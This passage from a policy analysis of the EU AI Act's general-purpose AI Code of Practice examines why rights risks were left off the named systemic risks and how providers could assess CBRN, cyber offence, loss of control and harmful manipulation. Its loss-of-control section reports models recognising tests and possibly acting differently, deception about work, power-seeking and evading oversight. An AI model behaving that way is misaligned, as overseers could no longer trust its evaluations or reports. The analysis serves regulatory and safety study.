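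The negotiators wrote that this was "never the intention" of the trilogue, the talks in which the Parliament and the Council agree on a law with the Commission's help. They are well placed to know, but a court would probably look first at the text of Article 3(65) and give little weight to a letter written nine months after the Act's adoption.

According to Bertuzzi, the signatories also argued that a hierarchy of systemic risks contradicts the Act. Article 3(65) names five interests without ranking them. But Article 56 calls for a code that identifies types of systemic risk, and a minimum list is compatible with the Act as long as it doesn't excuse providers from dealing with other risks that meet the definition. Under the March draft's preamble, gaps in the Code would not absolve providers of their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. "Entirely voluntary" was therefore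 too strong a description of the law, although a company might read the words "may choose" that way.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the Parliament, objected in particular to the "complex maze of additional narrowing criteria" that a risk to rights would have to meet. DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) quotes her and reports a warning from the newspaper de Volkskrant that companies would no longer have to test their systems for discriminatory or racist content.

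Civil society groups also sent Virkkunen a joint letter. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which works on digital rights, and the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online, each reproduced it under the title *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The groups acknowledged the chairs' efforts but objected to the "downgrading" of risks to fundamental rights and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. In a separate analysis, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT pointed out that Recital 110 explicitly mentions discrimination and privacy, and blamed their absence from the main list on a narrow interpretation of the Act. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the four working groups, warned that the draft was moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

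Industry's published complaints were mostly about the amount of work, which a shorter compulsory list of risks would reduce. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and criticised its reporting duties, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Hacker and colleagues describe the tension in the negotiations similarly: rights risks may be more likely to affect people now, but including them would make providers' costs more uncertain.

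Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was unhappy with the four risks that remained. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) objected that the draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while reducing transparency, a combination the company considered bad for smaller developers.

It is hard to say how much lobbying influenced the list. Fortune (2025) reported that the leading American AI companies had stepped up their campaign against parts of the Act, and mentioned pressure from the Trump administration. Two members of the Parliament later acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting process in general. None of this shows that a particular company got discrimination removed from the list, and the chairs gave legal reasons for the removal.

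### What the protest changed

The final text kept the same four risks but strengthened the rest of the taxonomy. In the version published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories now "will identify" systemic risks through a structured process and "will draw upon" the examples on the open list. The drafters added public mental health, freedom of information and concentration of power to those examples, and replaced financial stability with the wider term economic security. They also added two references to fundamental rights among the sources of risk: a capability to cause persistent and serious infringements of those rights, and a tendency to disregard them.

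The definition of harmful manipulation also changed. It now ends with a warning that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, "including exploitation based on protected characteristics". This covers a model that targets an ethnic minority with tailored fraud, but it would not normally cover a model that ranks the same minority's job applications too low, because nobody is manipulating the applicants.

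Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, and that providers had also obtained "important concessions". CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that he and Michael McNamara, who co-chair the Parliament's working group on the Act, welcomed the result as a balance between industry and civil society. The human rights organisation WITNESS said in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the text had put private-sector interests ahead of requests for stronger rights protection.

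Both assessments fit the changes. Benifei's side won a firmer duty to look for rights risks, and the companies kept a compulsory list that leaves those risks out. In the statement they published with the Code, the chairs mentioned only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They didn't specify the constraints, but they went on to say that the core of the legal definition is that a risk must be specific to frontier capabilities, so they probably meant that requirement.

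### Are rights risks specific to the frontier?

Hacker and colleagues call the Code's treatment of rights a compromise and describe the four named risks as largely traditional AI safety concerns. The most convincing reply to their criticism relies on the level reading of "specific", under which discrimination counts only if it is markedly worse with frontier models. The evidence on bias is mixed, and since a named risk applies to every covered model automatically, the drafters had good reason to name only risks they were confident would qualify.

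But this argument would have applied equally in December. Specificity to high-impact capabilities was the first of the considerations listed in the European Commission's second draft, and the chairs wrote that they had used them to select the five risks, which included discrimination. Twelve weeks later they removed discrimination from the selected risks, although Article 3(65) had not changed and their note on the new list cites no new research on bias. They may simply have applied the definition more strictly after reading the feedback. That would be legitimate, but it means that the Act allowed them either to include discrimination or to leave it out.

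The December wording suggests a possible legal reason for dropping discrimination from the list. It described discrimination as a risk from model *propensities*, while Article 3(65) requires a risk to be specific to high-impact *capabilities*. A tendency to prefer one group of applicants is hardly such a capability. However, loss of control stayed on the list, although it also depends partly on propensities, such as misalignment and power-seeking. One could answer that a power-seeking model becomes dangerous only when it is very capable, whereas a biased model can do harm even when it is simple. This difference is real, but it shrinks as companies give advanced models entire hiring or lending processes to run.

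Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* argues that rights risks don't have to be related only to a model's high-impact capabilities, and cites the negotiators' letter in support. The looser wording of Recital 111 partly supports this view, but it can't override Article 3(65), which requires a link to those capabilities in every case. Critics are more convincing when they argue that discrimination can meet this requirement.

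### Can rights risks return through the open list?

Defenders of the Code can reply that providers must still look for risks to rights and list those that qualify. The July 2025 text supports this reply much better than the March draft did. Hacker and colleagues cite the inclusion of discrimination among the examples to support their view that it is a systemic risk. This goes slightly too far, because the examples are only candidates and may not qualify.

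This reply is also hard to reconcile with the argument from specificity. The chairs removed discrimination from the compulsory list when they decided to focus on risks specific to the frontier, and a provider that finds it on the open list has to apply the same test. If rights risks generally fail that test, providers will consider them but are unlikely to classify them as systemic. If they sometimes pass, the open list matters, but their absence from the named risks can't be justified by saying that they are never specific to the frontier.

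The most coherent defence is that the drafters named the risks they expected to matter for nearly every covered model, and left the open list for risks that depend on how a particular model behaves and what people use it for. The text is consistent with that division. Its practical weakness is that providers have a commercial reason to keep their lists short.

### Do other EU laws cover them?

The chairs' statement that other laws "better address" some risks is often sensible. A bank that uses a model to score loan applications knows who applied and who was refused, while the model's developer usually doesn't. But nobody downstream of the developer is in a similar position to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon.

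The argument is weak as an interpretation of the Act. Article 3(65) makes no exception for risks that another law regulates. Recital 118 gives the DSA priority for models embedded in very large platforms, which would be unnecessary if overlap with another law were generally enough to exclude a risk. The final Code describes other Union laws as complementing it.

Existing law also has gaps. Article 34 of the DSA names non-discrimination, but Hacker and colleagues note that AI models outside platforms do not fall under the DSA as such. They add that the AI Act's risk-management rules for high-risk systems can deal with false output, but many ordinary chatbots are not high-risk. For intimate images, legislators had to add a specific ban in 2026 after the Grok scandal, which suggests that existing law was not enough when the chairs relied on it in March 2025.

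The drafters also applied the argument about other laws unevenly. If those laws are a reason to leave out discrimination, they are also a reason to leave out at least part of harmful manipulation, which remained compulsory. Article 5 of the Act already bans certain manipulative AI systems, and in the European Commission's third draft, the drafters used the guidelines on those bans to explain what the risk meant. Hacker and colleagues observe that manipulation also overlaps with the DSA.

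### Does the Code follow "international approaches"?

Appendix 1.4 of the final Code says that the four named risks take into account international approaches, and refers to Article 56(1) and Recital 110. This explains why CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control are among the four, but not why discrimination is left out, since Recital 110 attributes that concern to international approaches too.

The drafters' earlier test supports the same conclusion. In December they asked whether a risk was sufficiently recognised in documents such as the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process, the interim international scientific report on AI safety, and reports by the United Nations and the OECD. The resulting list included discrimination. The drafters removed the practical tests in March, saying that the tests could change and might depend on each signatory's situation. The phrase "taking into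 account" in Article 56(1) allows departures from international practice, so the four risks don't breach it. But anyone who defends leaving out the rights risks has to rely on the argument from specificity.

### Changing the list

The list was meant to change over time. In an appendix to the March draft, the chairs had already proposed reviews every two years and emergency updates. A two-year cycle starting from the Code's publication would put the first regular review in July 2027.

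Anyone who reviews the list will face the same legal question as the original drafters, because the amendments of July 2026 did not change Article 3(65). Better evidence could change the answer. If tests showed clearly more discrimination in new models than in old ones, the case for naming that risk would be much stronger than it was in March 2025. Even then, a company could decline to sign a longer list, since the third draft's preamble recognised that companies need to sign updates.

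The AI Office could also list the risks in its own guidelines. It suggested in a note in the December draft that the lists "might ultimately be better placed" there, because the definition of systemic risk has to mean the same for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code. If the guidelines named large-scale discrimination, Meta, which didn't sign, would know what the Commission expects, as would OpenAI, which did. The guidelines would also affect signatories without their having to sign again, because the final Code requires them to interpret the chapter in line with AI Office guidance.

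## Assessing the four named risks

A signatory has to assess every covered model for CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation risks, even if it doubts that the model could contribute to them. Appendix 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines each risk in two or three sentences, which the signatory has to turn into tests.

The Code's glossary affects how to read all four definitions. It treats the items after "including" as a minimum, not a complete list. Three of the definitions in Appendix 1.4 use "includes". If that word has the same meaning, a company must cover every item that follows it and look for others. The glossary also counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the "model", so a company needs to know what its model can do when it doesn't refuse. Many of the results below come from such versions, so they are better evidence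 of a model's abilities than of the help an ordinary user would get.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

The CBRN definition covers risks from "enabling" CBRN "attacks or accidents". A model enables an attack when it contributes to one that a person carries out. An accident needs no bad intent, so the definition would also cover a student who followed a model's mistaken advice in a laboratory and released something dangerous.

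The definition includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. In other words, more people could carry out an attack, or an attack could do more damage. Either can happen at any stage, from design and acquisition to use. NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation concerned with nuclear and biological threats, makes a similar distinction in its plans for a working group on biological evaluations, as does Anthropic in its thresholds. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

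The definition refers to an event, the attack or accident. To get from a capability score to the risk of that event, a company has to estimate whether the model's guidance changes what people manage to do and how many people the event would hurt.

### Uplift studies and the missing baseline

An uplift study measures how much a model changes what people can do. Researchers give the same harmless stand-in task to two groups with similar training. One group can use the model, while the other has only the internet or textbooks. Graders then mark the results without knowing which group each participant was in, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift.

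Suppose that 12 of 100 people finish the task with the model and 8 of another 100 finish it without. The success rate is 50% higher with the model, but chance alone could easily produce a gap of four people in groups of this size.

The result also depends on what the comparison group may use. If 11 of 100 people succeed with an older model, the new model's uplift is one person over that model, instead of four over no model. The comparison with no model measures AI's total contribution, while the comparison with an older model measures what the frontier adds. The second is closer to the level reading of Article 3(65). If a company publishes only one of these figures, readers cannot work out the other.

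*Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describes a virology trial that compared models. Participants using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Some of the gaps between models may reflect chance or differences between participants, since people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5.

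Anthropic collected estimates of what people could have done without Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said it would have been impossible to complete the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario involving rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days (120 hours at eight hours a day), up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5.

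That would be a large uplift, but the estimate rests on guesses about work that nobody did. Someone who has just spent many hours using a capable assistant may misjudge what a colleague and a search engine could have provided. Saving weeks of work is also less useful if the resulting plan would fail. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and the system card describes the model as poorly calibrated about which ideas are new and which technical details matter. Mowshowitz agrees that the model doesn't reach Anthropic's higher biological threshold, but asks what result would have done so.

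### Comparing biological assessments

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) tested OpenAI's model alone and did not measure how much it helps people. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions, excluding those it refused to answer, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test but lower on two other biology tests, and SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological capabilities. The high virology score also does not show that a novice with the model would outperform an expert in a laboratory, where people also need materials and practical skill.

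SecureBio's most consequential finding was that an early version with its external filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests in a test of evading biosecurity screening. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards refused throughout, so testing only those would not have revealed the weakness.

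Nobody can tell from these results whether Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra adds more to biological risk, because one assessment estimates working days and the other counts correct answers. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report by the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a general problem. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and the Code leaves them considerable discretion over all three.

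*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, a 2025 comparison of reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that each report included useful details missing from the other two. NTI adds that published evaluations vary in whether their tasks measure the intended ability and whether scores are stable across repeated runs and different graders.

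GovAI also criticises evaluations for concentrating on the standard public release. Trusted-access programmes, which give vetted customers a version with lighter safeguards, receive less consistent attention. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one such programme. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos. An assessment of Fable alone would miss the risk that a malicious actor gains access to an approved customer's account.

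One of GovAI's nine recommendations is to report biological uplift in a standard format. This would help most if the format also specified the baseline. Otherwise, one company could compare its model with a textbook and another with last year's chatbot, and their results could look comparable when they aren't.

The AI Office will also have its own evidence. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes a group that will help evaluate these risks, with SecureBio as a member and GovAI as a subcontractor. These organizations' preferences on testing and reporting could therefore influence what the AI Office expects from providers.

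The definition gives no figure for a "significant" reduction in barriers or increase in impact. Its general phrase includes accidents, but the details that follow concern malicious actors and weapons, so companies have little guidance on testing for accidents. Most of the evidence above is about biology, and a good result there does not remove the need to assess chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

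### Cyber offence

The cyber definition covers risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. Like the CBRN definition, it includes significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing their potential impact. Its four examples of how this could happen are finding software flaws automatically, writing code that exploits them, using that code in an operation, and scaling up attacks.

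Taken literally, "large-scale sophisticated" requires an attack to be both, which excludes a sophisticated break-in at one small firm and ten million crude scam emails. The examples are broader than this wording, because they include finding a flaw automatically, which is neither large-scale nor an attack. A company can reconcile the two by treating the examples as steps towards a large attack, but it then has to explain how its model could take someone from one step to the next.

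The definition therefore names an event, the attack, and several capabilities that make it easier. The harm comes later and depends on the target. The same intrusion could cost a retailer a day's sales or force a hospital to turn patients away.

Most of these capabilities also help defenders. Security engineers look for the same flaws as criminals, but to repair them rather than exploit them. Suppose a model finds 100 flaws in a widely used program. If a bank installs repairs for 90 of them within a week, attackers with the same model have ten left to use against it. A small water company that updates its software twice a year might be exposed to all 100 for months. A test of the model would give the same score in both cases, so the model's provider also needs outside information about how quickly defenders act. Appendix 1.3 lists this "offence-defence balance" among the sources of risk.

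Anthropic tries to separate the uses by controlling access. It allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code at every access level, while its filters block other activities it considers too risky. The company acknowledges that these filters also stop some harmless work. Stricter filters protect against more attackers but also withhold help from people trying to secure their own systems.

### The Zero Energy test

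Evaluators can test a model's ability to carry out an attack with a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports results from Zero Energy, the hardest range it has built, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its earlier range, "The Last Ones", which simulated a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in.

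GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure problem stopped its last run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model used as the control, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

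Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. But all 12 attempts were on the same range, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed elsewhere.

The test also differed from a real attack. The evaluators had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Under the Code, documenting such differences is one way for a company to demonstrate "external validity", meaning that results are a usable guide to behaviour outside the test. These differences make the result a poor estimate of what a criminal could do with the public version, but they explain much less about why the two newer models succeeded when GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

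That contrast suggests that the ability is specific to recent models, as the level reading of systemic risk requires, and does so more clearly than the biological results above. The low cost and lack of human help also suggest that the barriers to a serious intrusion have fallen. The test provides less evidence of scale. A thousand runs at $50 each would cost $50,000 in computing, but nobody knows how many real networks would be as vulnerable as Zero Energy or how quickly defenders would notice a campaign of that size. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

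The Code doesn't define "sophisticated" for cyber offence, but a description in its glossary could serve as a benchmark. For the rules on protecting models from theft, the glossary describes a strong non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A company could ask whether its model lets one person with little training do what such a team can do. This would be easier to test than "sophisticated" alone, though the description serves a different purpose in the Code.

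### Loss of control

Loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, because the definition uses "or". Control must also be reliable, so a model that obeys a shutdown command 99 times out of 100 could still meet the definition if the situation requires greater reliability.

Loss of control is defined as a condition that can occur without anyone being hurt. If an experimental model stopped following its operators' instructions for an hour inside a sealed test environment, the operators would have lost control of it, but nothing outside the environment would have been damaged. The eventual harm could be almost anything, from deleted files to a disabled power grid, so a provider needs a separate scenario to estimate severity. But for CBRN and cyber offence, the definitions already indicate what kind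 of attack or accident to consider.

Loss of control is defined as a risk that "may emerge" from several factors. Misalignment with human intent or values, resistance to changes in goals, and power-seeking are tendencies. Whether a model can replicate itself, improve itself, reason about itself, or create or improve other AI models depends mainly on its ability. Deception involves both, since a model must be able to deceive and must also do so. The other three definitions introduce their lists with "includes", so this list is weaker evidence of a required minimum than theirs.

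If careful ability tests show that a model can't evade its operators' controls or carry out long plans, its tendencies matter less because any attempt would probably fail. If it can do these things, evaluators also need to observe what it does when it has an opportunity, because ability tests don't show whether it would act. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) found almost no coverage of loss of control in public benchmarks, so they offer little help with this.

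The Code places both machine-learning research ability and misalignment under loss of control, but companies divide the subject differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers machine-learning research as one of four main risk areas and takes only an exploratory approach to misalignment. A provider that assessed research ability thoroughly and misalignment lightly would have examined the capabilities behind this risk much more closely than the propensities.

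Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI has made research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. The estimate is relevant to the ability to improve AI models, but it doesn't measure whether Anthropic's staff could stop or redirect the model. Faster research could give people less time to notice a loss of control, even if they still make every important decision.

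Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) tries to combine evidence on both sides. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't detected is very unlikely. It also addresses how likely safeguards would be to prevent a catastrophe if the model were misaligned. The argument doesn't depend on any single test, but several of its claims are about things Anthropic hasn't found, so their strength depends on how well Anthropic searched.

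That search has become harder to trust as models get better at recognising tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge used readings of the model's internal states to score each transcript from an automated behavioural audit. A score of at least 6 out of 10 meant that the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

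The post's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The model might behave better during tests, or it might play along with what it took to be an artificial scenario and behave worse. If evaluators saw harmful behaviour in 1% of all transcripts, but never in the 43% where the model thought it was being tested, the rate in the other 57% would be about 1.8%, which is a modest correction. The problem would be much greater if the model recognised mainly the most dangerous scenarios as tests, because evaluators would then have little reliable evidence of how it behaves in them.

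The Code's glossary suggests using reasoning records that represent what happens inside a model, and methods to measure or reduce the model's ability to evade oversight. Neither guarantees that the model will behave the same way in use as it does in a test.

OpenAI also tests its models' tendencies. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception" separate from its pages on AI self-improvement. Deception about routine work would be far from catastrophic, but people can't reliably direct a model that misleads them about what it has done.

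Anthropic's overall judgment also changed during 2026. Its Mythos 5.1 system card rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. These ratings are less precise than a test score, but the change shows that a company can revise its view because of what a model did, even if the model's measured abilities hardly changed.

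The definition is least clear about whose control counts. After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't shut down every copy, although each person running a copy can still switch that copy off. If "humans" meant the developer, every open-weight release would involve a loss of control. A narrower reading, under which control is lost only when no responsible person can direct the model, would avoid this result. It would still be debatable whether control is lost when someone steals a model and controls it perfectly, though the theft would be a serious security failure and could lead to any of the other named risks.

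### Harmful manipulation

The definition of harmful manipulation covers models that enable the "strategic distortion" of the behaviour or beliefs of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It particularly emphasises conversations with several exchanges and influence that people don't notice or can't reasonably detect.

The definition of harmful manipulation is the only one of the four to mention fundamental rights directly, in its closing warning. Loss of control comes closest among the others, because misalignment with human values can include disregard for those rights. Hacker and colleagues observe that the named risks otherwise hardly refer to fundamental rights.

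The definition of manipulation treats the distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour as the event to assess, and a provider has to work out any resulting harm separately. A false belief might lead someone to avoid medical treatment or cash in their savings, or it might have no practical effect.

The definition also relies on the word "distortion" to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. A doctor who uses facts to convince a patient to stop smoking changes a belief without distorting it. But the definition lists persuasion as a means alongside deception, so it may cover truthful messages too. Suppose a campaign uses a model to find voters who are anxious about crime and sends them only true stories about burglaries. Together, the stories may give a badly misleading picture, which a test that checks only for false statements would miss.

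"Strategic" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers a government or company that uses a model to influence an election. It may cover a model that pursues its own aim, although "enabling" better fits a model that helps someone else. It probably excludes a chatbot that gradually pushes millions of users in the same direction because of a flaw in its training, without anyone intending it. The provider would have to consider that danger through the open list, which includes public mental health and democratic processes.

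### Measuring persuasion and its consequences

In a typical persuasion experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement before and after discussing it with a model. A comparison group reads a neutral text or talks to the model about something unrelated instead. The *effect size* is the difference between the two groups' changes in agreement. If agreement rises by seven points on a 100-point scale in the first group and by two points in the comparison group, the effect is five points. Measuring how much a new model adds would require a comparison with a human persuader or an older model, as in an uplift study.

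Google DeepMind (2026) published a study of harmful manipulation in March and said that it also bases tests of its own models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on the study's evaluations. The company is concerned with capabilities that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour "in direct human-AI interactions" in ways that could cause severe harm.

This overlaps with the Code's definition, but the Code also covers personalised targeting, which needs no conversation. A political group could use a model to write a million different letters, and the recipients might never know that AI was involved. A provider that tested only how people respond to a chatbot would miss this kind of campaign.

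Even a clear effect in an experiment does not establish harm at scale. In a hypothetical example, a campaign offers 10 million voters a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, and 200,000 of them (2%) accept. If 5% of those people change how they intend to vote, that is 10,000 people, and if 40% of those changes last until election day, 4,000 votes change. This is 0.04% of the 10 million, which could decide a very close election but would not change the result of most.

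Now suppose that the chatbot is part of a product that half of the voters already use, and that the effect of each conversation stays the same. The campaign would reach 5 million people and change 100,000 votes, 25 times as many as before. The danger in this example comes mostly from how many people the chatbot reaches, so a provider can't assess the risk from an effect size alone. It also needs to know who can reach the public through its model, whether people return to the conversation, and how quickly the effect fades.

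The average effect on ordinary participants is even less informative about "high-stakes decision-makers". A single minister or central banker might matter more than thousands of voters, and an attacker could spend months studying that person. Officials may have advisers who catch a false claim, but they also make decisions under pressure with incomplete information. Experiments on paid volunteers can't establish whether these differences make officials easier or harder to manipulate, and experiments on real officials would raise ethical problems.

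The definition gives no minimum for a "large" population. A town of 20,000 people could be large enough to affect a local election but is small compared with the EU. This matters more for choosing scenarios than for identifying the risk, since harmful manipulation is always on the list. A provider could reasonably include both a broad campaign and an attempt to deceive one important person, because a safeguard that detects thousands of similar messages may miss a carefully written conversation with one target.

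### Comparing the four risks

One named risk can lead to another. A criminal might manipulate an employee into revealing a password and then use a model to attack the company's network. A model that had escaped human control might do both by itself. A provider needs to track such chains so that it doesn't count the same harm twice or leave it out because each team expected another to assess it.

A single overall score makes the four named risks harder to assess. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, which uses existing safety benchmarks to rate models on each risk. It also rewords test items without changing their intent and uses them in more complex tasks that models carry out as agents. Users can choose between average and worst-case results. The worst case is often more informative for safety, because good resistance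 to manipulation doesn't compensate for dangerous help with a biological weapon. Neither result measures the probability or severity of harm, which a provider still has to estimate.

It is also less clear than it was with earlier chatbots that a human attacker is needed. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that AI agents challenge the assumption that a system always acts through a human user. An agent could conceivably attack a network or deceive someone while pursuing an otherwise legitimate task. The table therefore separates the usual case from what could happen without an attacker.

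| Named risk | Possible harm | Intermediate event | Main capability | Relevant propensity | Is a human attacker necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Deaths, illness, contamination | An attack or accident | Giving guidance that normally requires expertise | Willingness to help with dangerous requests; unreliable advice | Usually for an attack; not for an accident |
| Cyber offence | Loss of essential services, stolen data or money | A large, sophisticated cyberattack | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Willingness to help attackers; disregard for legal limits | Usually, but an agent could act without one |
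| Loss of control | Depends on what the model does next | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Evading oversight, copying or improving itself | Misalignment, power-seeking, resistance to correction | No |
| Harmful manipulation | Damage to democracy or rights, harmful personal or official decisions | Distorted beliefs or behaviour | Persuading, deceiving, tailoring messages to individuals | Tendency to deceive or exploit weaknesses | Usually, but a model could manipulate people itself |

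## Setting risk tiers and judging a risk acceptable

After testing, a provider knows roughly what its model can do, but it still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Measure 3.4 of the Code calls for an estimate of harm, while Measure 4.1 calls for a scale based mainly on capabilities, and the two are not easy to reconcile.

Under Measure 3.4, the provider estimates the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk on its list. A provider can comply without giving a number, because the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows many formats, including a one-word score such as "moderate", a matrix that combines an "unlikely" event with "high" impact, and ranges of percentages and euros.

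Under Measure 4.1, the provider defines *risk tiers* for each risk in its Framework. It has to describe the tiers by model capabilities, and it may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not have reached at least one of them, so the provider has to add a tier if a model reaches the top one. The Framework also outlines the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when the provider will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far.

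If tiers don't suit a risk outside the named four, the provider may use other criteria. For discrimination in hiring, for example, it could accept the risk only while the gap between two groups' shortlisting rates stays below two percentage points. The provider must set tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation, although these are probably the hardest of the four to put on a capability scale.

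The provider then applies its criteria with a *safety margin*. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

The provider must judge the overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, notes that the Code prescribes no method for judging overall risk. It mentions the option of setting an overall limit, such as a yearly chance of at most 10% that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Without an overall limit, four risks could each be just acceptable but add up to an unacceptable total.

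Measure 4.2 allows the provider to continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must add safeguards and reassess, and where necessary withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It must also state in the Model Report the safety margin it used and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

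### An example: cyber offence

The figures in this example are invented. Two providers each test a model on 20 simulated intrusions into well-defended networks. Both put a model in Tier 2 if it completes at least 10 without human help, and in Tier 3 if it completes at least 18. Each model completes 13.

Both providers expect 200 criminal groups to try to use the model in a year. They estimate that a group has a 0.5% chance of carrying out a major attack without the model and a 2% chance with it, so the model adds 1.5 percentage points. They disagree only about how many groups will get past the safeguards.

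| Step | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Tier reached | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Groups that get past the safeguards | 5% of 200 = 10 | 10% of 200 = 20 |
| Added attacks per year | 10 × 1.5% = 0.15 | 20 × 1.5% = 0.30 |
| Added damage, at €200 million per attack | €30 million | €60 million |
| After a safety margin of three | €90 million | €180 million |
| Decision, with a limit of €100 million | Release | Add safeguards and reassess |

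If Provider B adds identity checks that reduce the 10% to 5%, it also arrives at €90 million and can release its model. The model would still be in Tier 2, because its ability to break into networks hasn't changed.

Provider A's decision depends just as much on its assumptions. With a safety margin of four, its figure would be €120 million, which is over the limit. If it counted all the damage done by groups using its model, rather than only the damage the model adds, it would also get 10 × 2% × €200 million × 3 = €120 million. The Code doesn't say which to count, though the level reading of "specific" supports counting only added damage.

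The tier describes what the model can do, but whether the risk is acceptable also depends on who will try to misuse the model, what stops them, how much damage they would do and how much damage the company is willing to accept. The Code partly addresses this by allowing risk estimates in tier definitions and requiring the company to justify its criteria. But a company could still define its tiers by capability alone, attach safeguards to each, and call the risk acceptable once those safeguards are in place. The risk estimate from Measure 3.4 would then have little influence on the decision.

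### The case for capability tiers

The best argument for capability tiers is that a company can measure capabilities before release, when there is no harm to measure yet. In the example, anyone with access to the model can repeat the 20 intrusions. Nobody can check beforehand whether 200 groups will try to misuse it, and even afterwards many attempts would go unnoticed.

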